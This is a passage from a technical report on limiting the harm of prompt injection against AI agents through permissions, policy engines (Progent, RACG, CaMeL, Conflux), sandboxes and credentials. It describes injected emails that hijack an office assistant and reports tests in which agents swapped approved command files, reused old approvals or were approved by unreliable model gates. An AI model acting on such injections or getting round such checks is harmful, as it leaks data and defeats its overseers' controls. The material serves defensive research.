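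If the whole company shared one office assistant, these measures would stop a junior employee from using it to read salary files. They would do little against the outsider's email, because NVIDIA's rule guards against a possible attack by the user, who is the victim in an indirect injection. The manager is allowed to open the budget and write to people outside the company, so a request to send the budget to the attacker passes every check.

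A rule for this case came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the version David C quotes, a model that processes information from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's. When the office assistant reads the outsider's email, it can do only what the outsider could do, so it can't open the company drive or write as the manager. It can still fetch the budget for a colleague who messages it and is allowed to see the budget.

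The reduction in permissions has to last as long as the text remains in the context, because the model can act on a paragraph several steps after reading it. If the context holds messages from several people, the assistant should have only the permissions they all share. One email from an outsider would therefore stop it from answering any colleague until it restarted with an empty context. The rule also depends on correctly identifying who wrote each passage. If a colleague forwards the outsider's email, the software must attribute the forwarded part to the outsider, or the attack works again.

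In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) had earlier described a simpler way to recognise a dangerous agent. He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. The third is easy to overlook because even a link that the user clicks can carry data out.

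Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It labels three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for example by deleting a file, or communicate externally.

Within one session, which ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context, an agent should have no more than two of the three. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the inclusion of state changes, because the trifecta covers only stolen data and an injected instruction to delete files can be just as harmful.

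The office assistant has all three properties. Meta's own example, an "Email-Bot", is nearly the same agent, and its three solutions carry over:

- Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. The outsider's message never reaches the model, but the manager has to read all outside mail personally.
- Without B, it has no access to the manager's existing mail or to the drive. An attacker can't steal the budget through it, but the assistant can't answer questions about the budget either.
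- Without unsupervised C, it may send email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The assistant keeps most of its usefulness, and the manager has more to review.

An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. Meta describes an agent that starts by browsing the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A hidden instruction from a web page would still be in the context and might distort the agent's work, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

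Willison soon found a flaw in the rule. It allows an agent to process untrusted input and change things as long as it has no access to private data or sensitive systems, but such an agent can still do harm. For example, an attacker could make a company's public chatbot post insults from the company's account. Willison noted that adding an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

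The rule can also permit too much access. In another of Meta's examples, a coding agent works on live company systems but reads only material from vetted authors. The agent satisfies the rule no matter how many systems it can change, and a mistake could still take one down. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege. A developer could use the Rule of Two to find dangerous combinations and least privilege to reduce the access that remains.

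### The argument for permissions as the fallback

The case for relying on permissions when other defences fail has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some attacks will get past the other defences.
2. A hijacked agent can do at most what its permissions allow.
3. Software can enforce permissions without recognising the attack.
4. Restricting an agent's permissions therefore limits the harm that an attack can do.

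Tests of current models and detectors support the claim that some attacks will get through, although a particular company may never face one. Part of the argument for least privilege would hold even if researchers solved prompt injection, because the assistant could still make mistakes, such as emailing the wrong Anna.

The claim that a hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow is true by definition if "permissions" covers everything the surrounding systems will do at the agent's request. The list of permissions on an administrator's screen is usually shorter. It may include "read files" but not show that an image in the assistant's answer can carry data out when the answer appears on the screen, or that a payments agent acts on whatever the assistant saves.

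The agent must also be unable to change its own permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user, O'Hara, could ever gain access to a certain file. To find out, the administrator must check O'Hara's rights to the file, whether O'Hara can change those rights, and whether O'Hara can change who is able to change them. An assistant that can edit its own settings file, or approve its own requests for access, can gain far more power than its current permissions give it. A software flaw could also let it exceed its limits, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went well beyond what anyone had meant to allow.

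The premise about enforcement is the strongest of the three, because a monitor can refuse every email to an outside address without working out why the agent wants to send one. Writing the rule is harder. If a company asks a language model to derive permissions from each task, the model may grant too many, and an attacker who can influence what the model reads may also be able to influence the permissions. A person who writes fixed rules in advance avoids this problem but can't foresee every task.

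The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but limiting harm helps only if the limit is low enough. An assistant that sends the budget to colleagues must be able to read the budget. If leaking that file would ruin the company, removing every other permission would not prevent that. Christodorescu and colleagues list the security principles violated in each of eleven attacks on agents, and they list least privilege for fewer than half. Tighter permissions might have reduced the damage in some of the other attacks, but the researchers did not identify excessive permissions as the fault in those cases.

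Permissions still have an advantage that better detection lacks. Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance each year that an injection succeeds, and a loss of $5 million if it does. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. The company could improve its detector or narrow the agent's permissions:

| Measure | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 |
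| Detector that stops nine in ten of these attacks | 0.2% | $5 million | $10,000 |
| Permissions that cut the loss by nine-tenths | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Both | 0.2% | $500,000 | $1,000 |

The detector and narrower permissions reduce the expected loss equally, but only narrower permissions reduce the worst loss. Their benefit also depends less on guesses about the attacker. If attackers learned to evade the new detector, the company's expected loss would return to $100,000. If the company had narrowed permissions instead and attacks became ten times as likely to succeed, its expected loss would also be $100,000, but no single attack could cost more than $500,000. The table also shows that using both measures is far better than using either alone.

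Restricting an agent's permissions may not always be the best way to limit harm. Backups can make a deletion easy to reverse, and a company can decide not to use an agent at all. Restricting permissions is most attractive when the harm is irreversible, as with a leaked file, and the agent can do most of its work without the permission that makes the harm possible.

### Three permission sets for the office assistant

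Comparing three versions of the office assistant makes the size of that trade-off easier to judge. All three can read the manager's mail and the files the manager can open. The full-access version can also do anything else the manager can do with them. The read-only version can only show text to the manager. The third version can save drafts in the manager's mailbox but has no tool for sending them.

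| Permissions | Worst outcome of a successful injection | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The attacker receives or destroys every file the manager can reach, and sends false messages in the manager's name | None |
| Read-only | The manager believes a false summary and acts on it, for example by paying a fake invoice | The manager writes every reply and attaches every file |
| Drafts that a person sends | The manager also overlooks a wrong recipient or attachment and sends confidential files | The manager checks every draft, and nothing goes out while the manager is away |

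The first version breaks the Rule of Two because it has all three properties and no supervision. The read-only version has only A and B, provided its display doesn't automatically load images from the web, the route EchoLeak used. The draft version relies on the manager to supervise C.

Suppose the manager answers 40 messages a day, and takes three minutes to write a reply or 30 seconds to check a draft. Replies would take two hours a day with the read-only assistant, but only 20 minutes with the one that writes drafts. Full access would save those 20 minutes too, but it would let a single successful email attack reach every file. For most companies, the time saved would not justify that risk.

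The draft version gets less safe as the manager gets busier. At five seconds a draft, the manager finishes in a little over three minutes but is unlikely to notice that an attachment is last year's salary list. The company can make the check easier by displaying the recipient and attachments prominently, and by letting routine replies to a fixed list of colleagues go out without approval. Skipping approval would mean that an injected email could make the agent send files to those colleagues, though not to the attacker. NVIDIA recommends a similar division of work for other tools. For instance, an agent could give the user a link to a completed appointment form, which the user can correct before submitting.

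None of the three versions limits what the assistant may read, so one careless click on "send" could release any file the manager can open. If the assistant could read only the mail and the budget folder, the worst draft would contain much less. Removing this assistant's sending tool and limiting which files it can read would together reduce the risk more than either measure alone.

### Which safeguard comes last

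Security engineers disagree about which safeguard a company should rely on when the others fail. Chennabasappa and colleagues propose LlamaFirewall, arguing that no deterministic solution exists. David C wants designers to focus on deterministic safeguards that limit what a system can do, instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

Chennabasappa and colleagues are right if they mean only that no deterministic check can recognise every prompt injection, because such a check can still limit what an injection achieves. CaMeL, for example, makes an agent write its plan as code, which ordinary software can then analyse. Willison reviewed this design on 11 April 2025, less than three weeks before the LlamaFirewall paper appeared. Chennabasappa and colleagues don't reject fixed rules, since they also want their monitor to help enforce policies written for particular uses.

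Meta itself had moved closer to David C's position by October 2025. Its Rule of Two applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, which implies that they couldn't then. Meta prefers to satisfy the rule with conventional software restrictions and human approval. It mentions using LlamaFirewall to approve an agent's actions in place of a person only as a subject for further research.

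Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control". They call refusing tool calls by default, with specific exceptions, the most critical design pattern for agent security. Help Net Security describes it as the part that still works when the others fail. Rittenhouse runs security products at AWS and so has a stake in the advice, and the article gives no test results for it. The reasoning is still sound, because a refused tool call stays refused whatever has happened to the model.

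Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "last". A detector can be the last check to run. After a policy engine has confirmed that the assistant may email Anna in finance, a second model could still detect that the attachment has nothing to do with her question, which a rule about recipients can't do. That is a good use for AlignmentCheck. But a company also has to decide which safeguard it will rely on to prevent a loss it can't accept. An adaptive attacker can search for a message that gets past AlignmentCheck, while no message can give the assistant a tool it doesn't have. Permissions should therefore be the last safeguard in this second sense, even if a detector runs after them.

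The word "backstop" describes this role well enough, but permissions are harder to add later than the word may suggest. In baseball, a backstop is a fence behind the catcher that can be put up after the rest of the field is finished. If a company builds its assistant around one account that can open the whole drive, its staff will soon depend on tasks that need that access. Narrowing the account a year later means finding out which tasks will break and persuading people to give some of them up.

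Tymshare's engineers had this problem with the rules for opening files. According to Hardy, every time they allowed a new case, they created security holes in programs that had been secure, and every time they added a restriction, they broke legitimate programs. The last time he wrote the conditions down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Saltzer and Schroeder also mention doubts about whether anyone can successfully change the basic design of a system built without protection.

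Restrictions added late can still work when they close a specific route. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft by prompt injection, and says that vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. These fixes were easier than redesigning the whole product because each removed only one outlet. But they came after somebody had found the flaw, and a company can't count on a friendly researcher finding it first. For the office assistant, it is easiest to leave out the sending tool before anyone has got used to having it.

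## How an agent's permissions are enforced

Because an agent's model only writes requests, the office assistant's permissions hold only if the software that carries out those requests enforces them.

### One tool call from proposal to execution

In a well-protected system, a request to email the October budget to Anna in finance goes through these steps:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, here a recipient and an attachment.
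2. A policy engine compares the call with the rules for the current task. It allows the call, refuses it or asks the manager.
3. A proxy, which is a program that passes requests on to another service, adds a credential for the mail server.
4. The operating system and the network apply their own limits to the assistant's process, which can open only certain folders and connect only to the proxy.
5. The mail server checks what the credential permits and sends the email. The result goes into the context, and a record goes into a log that the agent can't edit.

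The policy engine can block only the calls that reach it. If the assistant also had a code interpreter, a hijacked model could write a program that contacts the attacker's server without using the email tool. A network limit would block that connection, but it couldn't replace the policy engine, because emails to Anna and to the attacker both leave through the same mail server.

An attacker may also exploit the time between the check and the execution. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system in which an agent submits a file of commands for approval and a separate program runs it. An early version checked only what the agent said it intended, so the agent could swap the file after approval. In two of seven such tests, the swapped commands deleted a decoy file. In the corrected version, each approval includes a fingerprint calculated from the exact bytes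 of the file, and the program recalculates it before running anything. The system also blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval until approvals became single-use.

### Why the model can't give the verdict

According to Jing, control C9.5.3 of OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard 1.0 (2026) requires that application logic or a policy engine, never the model, enforce access decisions. Instructing the model to refuse forbidden actions is therefore not enough to meet the standard.

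Jing also tested the alternative of instructing models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Given this instruction, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 150 proposed actions five times each. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

Those figures make the models look worse than they were because they count a request for confirmation as permission. That is reasonable if a hijacked agent can approve its own requests, but not if a person answers them. A follow-up study on Linux, *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026), reports the two outcomes separately for three models of unverified identity. When an action called for refusal, the models failed to refuse in 82% to 98% of cases, but immediately approved the action in only 4% to 52.5%.

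The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 48.7% to 71.3% of the Windows cases, so a company can't predict what such a check will permit.

Even a perfectly consistent model couldn't tell the genuine auditors from the false ones if their messages were identical. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves this for the general case and concludes that the missing information is a record, kept outside the model, of who wrote what.

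### A policy for the office assistant

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to answer anyone who is waiting for the October budget. A policy for that task might look like this:

```
TASK     "Answer anyone who is waiting for the October budget"
EXPIRES  60 minutes after the manager's request

FORBID   send_email    if any recipient is outside the company
ALLOW    read_inbox    if the messages are from the last 14 days
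ALLOW    search_drive  if the folder is Finance/Budgets
ALLOW    send_email    if every recipient is on the budget list
                       and the only attachment is October.xlsx
ASK      send_email    if some recipient is not on the budget list
                       and the only attachment is October.xlsx
REFUSE   everything else
```

The budget list names the colleagues who may see the file, and the assistant can't edit it. The engine reads the rules from the top and applies the first one that fits. Anna's message and the outsider's invoice then lead to different results:

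| Stage | Legitimate request | Hijacked request |
|---|---|---|
| Message in the inbox | Anna asks for the October budget | An invoice includes an instruction to forward the budget |
| Call the model writes | Email October.xlsx to Anna | Email October.xlsx to an outside address |
| First rule that fits | ALLOW, because Anna is on the list | FORBID, because the recipient is outside the company |
| Result | The proxy adds the credential and the server sends the email | The proxy never receives the call, and the model gets an error message |

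The policy also has a time limit. If the outsider's message arrived the next morning, the policy would have expired and the assistant couldn't send anything.

The policy is too strict in places. If the assistant tried to email Anna that the budget would be ready on Friday, the engine would block the message because it has no attachment. The manager could add a rule to allow it, but writing a rule for every such exception would soon take more of the manager's time than email does.

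### Progent: a model writes the rules and code enforces them

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy for each task. Each rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and sets conditions on its arguments. When the agent makes a call, Progent's code checks the forbid rules for that tool, then the allow rules, and blocks the call if none applies. The agent normally receives an error message explaining why the call was blocked, so it can try another way to finish the task.

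An agent often discovers what it needs only as it works, so the policy has to change along the way:

1. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the policy model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and writes an initial policy.
2. After each call, the policy model decides whether the policy may need an update. It doesn't receive the result of the call at this point, so an injection there can't influence the decision.
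3. If an update may be necessary, the policy model reads the result and writes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, compares the two policies. If the new one allows nothing that the old one blocked, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. An update from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and an expansion otherwise. Suppose the current policy lets the assistant email Anna and Ben. A new policy that lets it email only Anna is a narrowing. One that lets it email Anna and Carol is an expansion, even though it also covers two people, because the solver can find a call, an email to Carol, that only the new policy allows.

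In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy model proposes adding those tools, an expansion that someone approves. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this instruction leads the policy model to propose access to the email tool, the solver identifies another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

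Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "monotonic confinement". Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink:

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Progent is designed for an honest user and an attacker who may control anything a tool returns, but not the model or its standing instructions. For Progent to work, every tool call has to go through it, so if a company installs it as a proxy, it doesn't cover tools built into the agent. It also doesn't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product, or one that only changes what the agent writes to the user.

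*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its own constraints. The warning appears to describe a version of Progent without the solver. The solver now prevents this from happening silently, but it can still happen if the approver isn't paying attention.

Shi and colleagues tested that case by approving every expansion automatically, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They say task completion was maintained on both benchmarks and show the results in charts.

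Automatic approval removes the guarantee, so these figures show how well GPT-4o writes policies rather than what the solver adds. The initial policy accounted for most of the reduction in attacks, cutting attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to approve, but AgentDojo's tasks may be more predictable than a manager's.

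### Risk-Aware Causal Gating: hiding tools until they are authorised

Progent refuses a forbidden call after the model has written it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), that instead removes dangerous tools from the list the model can choose from. RACG shows a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised it.

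People write a contract for each tool in advance. It states what must be true before the tool can run, what becomes true afterwards, how risky the tool is and which authorisations it requires. Sending an email, for example, is high-risk and requires a confirmed recipient. At each step, ordinary code then does the following:

1. It searches for the cheapest sequence of calls that leads from the current state to the goal.
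2. It takes the tools that could come next in that sequence and hides any risky one that lacks an authorisation.
3. If no tools are left, it shows one that can obtain the missing authorisation, such as a request for the user to confirm the recipient.
4. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

RACG scores a sequence of tool calls by adding the number of calls to *λ* times their total risk, and it chooses the sequence with the lowest score. A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. For example, an agent might be able to reach its goal with either one high-risk call or four low-risk ones. At *λ* = 2, the high-risk call scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and the four low-risk calls score 4, so RACG chooses the low-risk calls. At *λ* = 0.5, the high-risk call scores 3, so RACG chooses it instead. RACG still hides the high-risk tool, and the task stalls if nothing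 can supply the authorisation to use it.

The attacker in this model can put instructions in emails, files and web pages, but no instruction can make the agent call a hidden tool. This guarantee holds only if the surrounding software rejects all calls to hidden tools, the contracts are correct and attackers can't forge an authorisation.

Iyer and Babu tested the method with a simulated agent that obeyed every injection if the requested tool was visible:

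| Tools the agent could choose from | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Ten closest keyword matches | 100% | 100% |
| All that could run at that point | 75% | 100% |
| Only the next ones on the path to the goal | 25% | 100% |
| RACG, *λ* = 2 | 0% | 100% |
| RACG, *λ* = 0.5 | 0% | 89% |

When the attackers could forge authorisations, RACG's attack rate rose from 0% to 25%. Seven real models gave the same results as the simulated agent, 25% without the authorisation check and 0% with it. This agreement is limited evidence because Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, and exactly a quarter of them included a dangerous shortcut. The test software also made the models choose a tool where possible, so they had little chance to refuse. The results confirm that the mechanism works as designed but provide little evidence about attack rates elsewhere. Iyer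 and Babu call the lack of an independent benchmark the most important gap.

RACG wouldn't protect the office assistant by itself. Once the manager has confirmed Anna as a recipient, the email tool becomes visible. An injected instruction can then still change the address, because RACG doesn't check the arguments of an authorised tool. Under the benchmark's contracts, reading an email can also confirm a recipient. Even if the software takes the sender's address from verified records, the address shows only who wrote the message, not whether that person should receive the budget. A company could use RACG to decide which tools to show the agent, and a policy like the assistant's to check each call.

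### CaMeL: planning before reading

With Progent and RACG, the model that chooses the next tool call has already read whatever the attacker wrote. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before either of its models reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls and stores the quarantined model's answers as values that the privileged model doesn't read.

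One of their example plans has three steps:

1. Read the messages in a chat channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the plan already exists. But the attacker can post a false address for Bob, and the agent will send the message there.

CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or blocks the call. A policy could block any address that came from the public channel. If the office assistant ran on CaMeL, an outsider might trick the quarantined model into reporting that the outsider was waiting for the budget. The interpreter would then reach the call that sends the file, but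 a policy could block it because the outsider isn't among the file's permitted readers.

CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text can't change which steps the plan contains, provided that the user's request, the standing instructions and some of the tools are trustworthy and the interpreter has no flaws. Protection against false values depends on the policies developers write. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a rival system, identifies a weak point in the implementation. When a plan fails, CaMeL tries again using the error message, which may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages to limit the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

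The results depend on which of these protections is switched on. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in Debenedetti and colleagues' own tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task completion. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a much larger drop in task completion on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5% of them with its policies on. Turning the policies off roughly doubled that rate but let some injections succeed. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a rival approach, which is a reason for its writers to emphasise the drop. Still, the result is plausible for banking, where an agent often has to take an amount or account number from a document that someone else wrote.

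*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that designs that fix the plan in advance struggle when the untrusted data specify the steps. Alice's to-do list is an example, because the privileged model can't plan steps it isn't allowed to read. Progent can handle the list, but someone has to approve the extra tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* also notes that policies are hard to write for an agent that operates a screen, because the danger of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

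Software can also check all of a fixed plan before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in CaMeLoT to enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring that every incident ticket an agent opens is eventually closed. Schneider's monitor can't enforce such a rule, but CaMeLoT can reject a plan that never closes the ticket and ask the privileged model to repair it. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it may also reject some safe plans.

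*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents. A value keeps its labels when one agent passes it to another, and untrusted values can't enter the receiving agent's instructions. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), Ji, Wu and colleagues instead label the agents, tools and databases, and block forbidden routes between them. Their system could stop a false invoice from reaching the payments agent through a folder shared with the office assistant, if someone has written a rule against that route. They report that no attack in their tests succeeded.

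### Conflux: permission from everyone who influenced the action

Conflux also tracks where information came from, but it uses the access rules an organisation already has, such as who may edit which file, rather than requiring new policies. It labels everything the model reads with a principal, meaning a user or agent who can author information. It allows an action only if every principal whose information influenced the action has permission to perform it.

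Suppose the manager asks the assistant to enter colleagues' corrections in the October budget, and Anna has sent one. The assistant can make the change because the manager and Anna are both allowed to edit the file. If the assistant has also read the outsider's email, the outsider counts as an influence too, and Conflux blocks the edit because the outsider isn't allowed to edit the file.

This is close to the rule that David C quotes, which reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt turn the idea into a theorem with five assumptions:

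- Every action goes through the check.
- The records name everyone who influenced the action, even if someone has copied their words into a new document.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action that runs is the one that passed the check, under the permissions in force at that moment.
- At least one principal is on record, and none is unknown.

The assumption that the records are accurate is the hardest to meet. An attacker who controls a message gateway can influence the agent by delivering some messages and blocking others. Because the attacker writes nothing, the records may list only the honest authors.

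Because each new author can only remove permissions, the order in which an agent reads matters. If the assistant reads the whole inbox before making any changes, one email from an outsider blocks every change. It could instead handle Anna's message in a separate run that never includes the outsider's email. Conflux includes a planning method that looks for such arrangements, but none of them helps if a single action needs information from both messages.

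The theorem covers less of the office assistant's work than this example suggests. It excludes messages, for which Conflux has separate rules, and it doesn't show that a recipient is safe, so it doesn't rule out the assistant leaking the budget by email. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't claim that agents remain useful under the rule. Their AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so the runs give no evidence of how well Conflux stops harmful actions.

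### What separation of duties costs

In Jing's system, a planner drafts an action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor runs approved actions and an auditor reviews the log. The gate applies 17 written rules and uses no language model. The threat model treats the agent itself as the attacker and lets it write any command. The system has been tested on harmful actions.

The benchmark has 313 cases. The attack figures below come from 117 dangerous commands in disguise, such as ones that refer to a protected file by an alternative name. The refusals come from 54 ordinary tasks:

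| Configuration | Disguised attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of the command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

An attack counts as getting through if the gate only asks for confirmation, as in the test of the models. The sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the four roles. Text rules miss many disguises because one file can have several names, whereas the operating system has to identify the actual file before opening it.

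The sandbox also caused every refusal of an ordinary task. Jing traces these refusals to a mismatch between the gate, which allowed work in a temporary folder, and the sandbox, which allowed work only in the main working folder. Better configuration might therefore allow some of these tasks without weakening the protection.

The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect. The similar totals are partly a coincidence, because these were not the same five attacks the model had predicted. In the real test, one attack deleted a file outside the working folder, on another drive that the sandbox didn't protect against deletions.

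All these figures come from one researcher's own benchmark on one Windows machine. In the Linux follow-up, the gate prevented the harm that 25 of 65 test commands caused without it, and it blocked no harmless command. Jing adds that the gate can't observe effects outside the file system or track how one command affects the next.

### Credentials, accounts, networks and isolation

The sandbox is one of several ordinary security controls that limit an agent even when the policy engine makes a mistake. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains how to set them up for Claude Code, its coding agent, and for the Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents.

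Like NVIDIA, Anthropic recommends keeping credentials away from the model. It suggests using a proxy that adds the password or key to each request. The proxy can also restrict which services the agent reaches and log every request. A hijacked agent can still misuse any service the proxy connects it to, but it can't give an attacker the credentials to use elsewhere.

The credential should expire soon and cover only certain operations. A draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes issuing such credentials only when an agent needs them and has declared what it intends to do, according to Jing. The office assistant's credential might last an hour and allow only sending email from the manager's account. If it leaked after 50 minutes, a thief would have ten minutes to use it and couldn't open the company drive with it.

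A read-only account works similarly. If the assistant uses an account that can read the company drive but not change it, the drive blocks every deletion, even if the assistant's rules mistakenly allow one. For files on the agent's machine, Anthropic's guide advises sharing only the folders the agent needs, preferably as read-only. The agent can still read everything in those folders, and project folders often contain passwords and access keys, so the guide lists common files to remove before sharing. When an agent has to edit files, the system can store the edits in a separate layer for a person to inspect and then apply or discard.

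A company can restrict network access by blocking every connection from the agent's environment except one to a proxy, which forwards requests only to approved sites. The agent can still send data to any approved site, so sites where anyone can post are poor choices. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's lightweight sandbox relies on the site name a program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a malicious program may be able to disguise its destination. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this but is more complicated to run.

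Isolated execution limits the damage if the agent runs malicious code. A container gives a program its own view of the files and network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A flaw in the kernel could therefore let the program escape. gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of a container's requests before they reach the real kernel, but it can make programs that constantly open and close files run 10 to 200 times slower. A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives comparably strong isolation. Anthropic says one lightweight type starts in under an eighth of a second.

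The right level of isolation depends on what the agent runs. The office assistant only calls a few fixed tools, so a container whose only connection is to the proxy is probably enough. The case for gVisor or a virtual machine is much stronger for a coding agent that downloads and runs strangers' programs.

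## What limited permissions do not prevent

Every rule in the office assistant's policy works by refusing actions. If the assistant requests a harmful action that the policy allows, the proxy and the mail server will carry it out like any other request. How well the fallback works therefore depends on how much harm an agent can do with the permissions it needs to be useful.

### Harmful use of a permitted action

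The assistant is allowed to email October.xlsx to anyone on the budget list. Suppose an outsider's message gets it to send the file to everyone on that list, with a false note that the finance department has frozen all spending. The policy engine allows the email because the recipients and the attachment are permitted. The attacker gets no data, but several departments may cancel their orders. The policy has no rule about the text of a message, and banning the word "frozen" wouldn't stop the same lie in other words.

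Iyer and Babu, whose method hides risky tools until a trusted step authorises them, list the failures it does not prevent. Apart from forged authorisations, each has a counterpart in the office assistant:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Misuse of a high-risk tool after authorisation | The manager confirms Anna as a recipient, and the assistant sends her a false message |
| Wrong details in an authorised call | The assistant sends Anna the salary list instead of the budget |
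| Incorrect description of a tool | Someone labels the calendar tool low-risk, unaware that invitations can carry attachments |
| Model errors with low-risk tools | The assistant opens last year's budget and answers from it |
| Injections that manipulate low-risk tools | An email makes the assistant search the wrong folder, so it reports that a contract doesn't exist |

Most permission systems share these weaknesses. A rule that checks the attachment's name would stop the assistant from attaching the salary list, but no access rule ensures that it reads the budget for the right year.

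Such failures can also be hard to investigate. *Managing Malevolent AI Agents*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, points out that a fully authenticated agent can take unintended actions while the logs show a system behaving correctly. If Anna receives a false message, the log records an authorised email from the right account to a colleague. If agents share that account, the log may not show which one sent the email. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals, 43% said their organisations' agents use shared or generic accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026).

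Narrower rules can prevent some of this harm. In Jing's Linux tests, the policy gate stopped all 25 harmful commands. Eight of the 25 still did damage when the same policy was enforced by AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what each program may access. One reason is that permission to write in a folder includes permission to destroy what is already there.

A company can also limit the size of a permitted action. Suppose an agent may pay existing suppliers up to $200 an hour. In a survey by the security vendor Trellix, 600 heads of information security said it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond (Help Net Security, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 2026). A hijacked agent could therefore misspend about $3,000 (15 hours at $200 an hour) before anyone stopped it. The company can set the limit low enough that it could afford the loss,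 as long as its ordinary payments still fit under the limit. A limit on the number of files gives less protection against leaks, because one file may contain all the sensitive information.

### Permissions that are harmless apart

An administrator who reviews permissions separately could reasonably approve letting an agent read a company's files and letting it post to a public website, but an agent with both permissions can publish the files. An agent that can read the files but can't send anything out can reveal them only to its user, while one that can post but can't open any files can publish only what it already has in its context.

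Iyer and Babu give each tool a fixed risk level, and they acknowledge that this method can miss tools that are dangerous only in combination. Two people labelled the tools independently and took the higher label when they disagreed, for example over a calendar edit that could move a legal deadline. This is a sensible way to judge single tools, but each tool's label may be correct even when using two tools together is dangerous.

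Reviewing every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical as an agent gains more of them. An agent with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 tools make 190 pairs. If causing harm requires three tools, a reviewer has 1,140 groups to consider.

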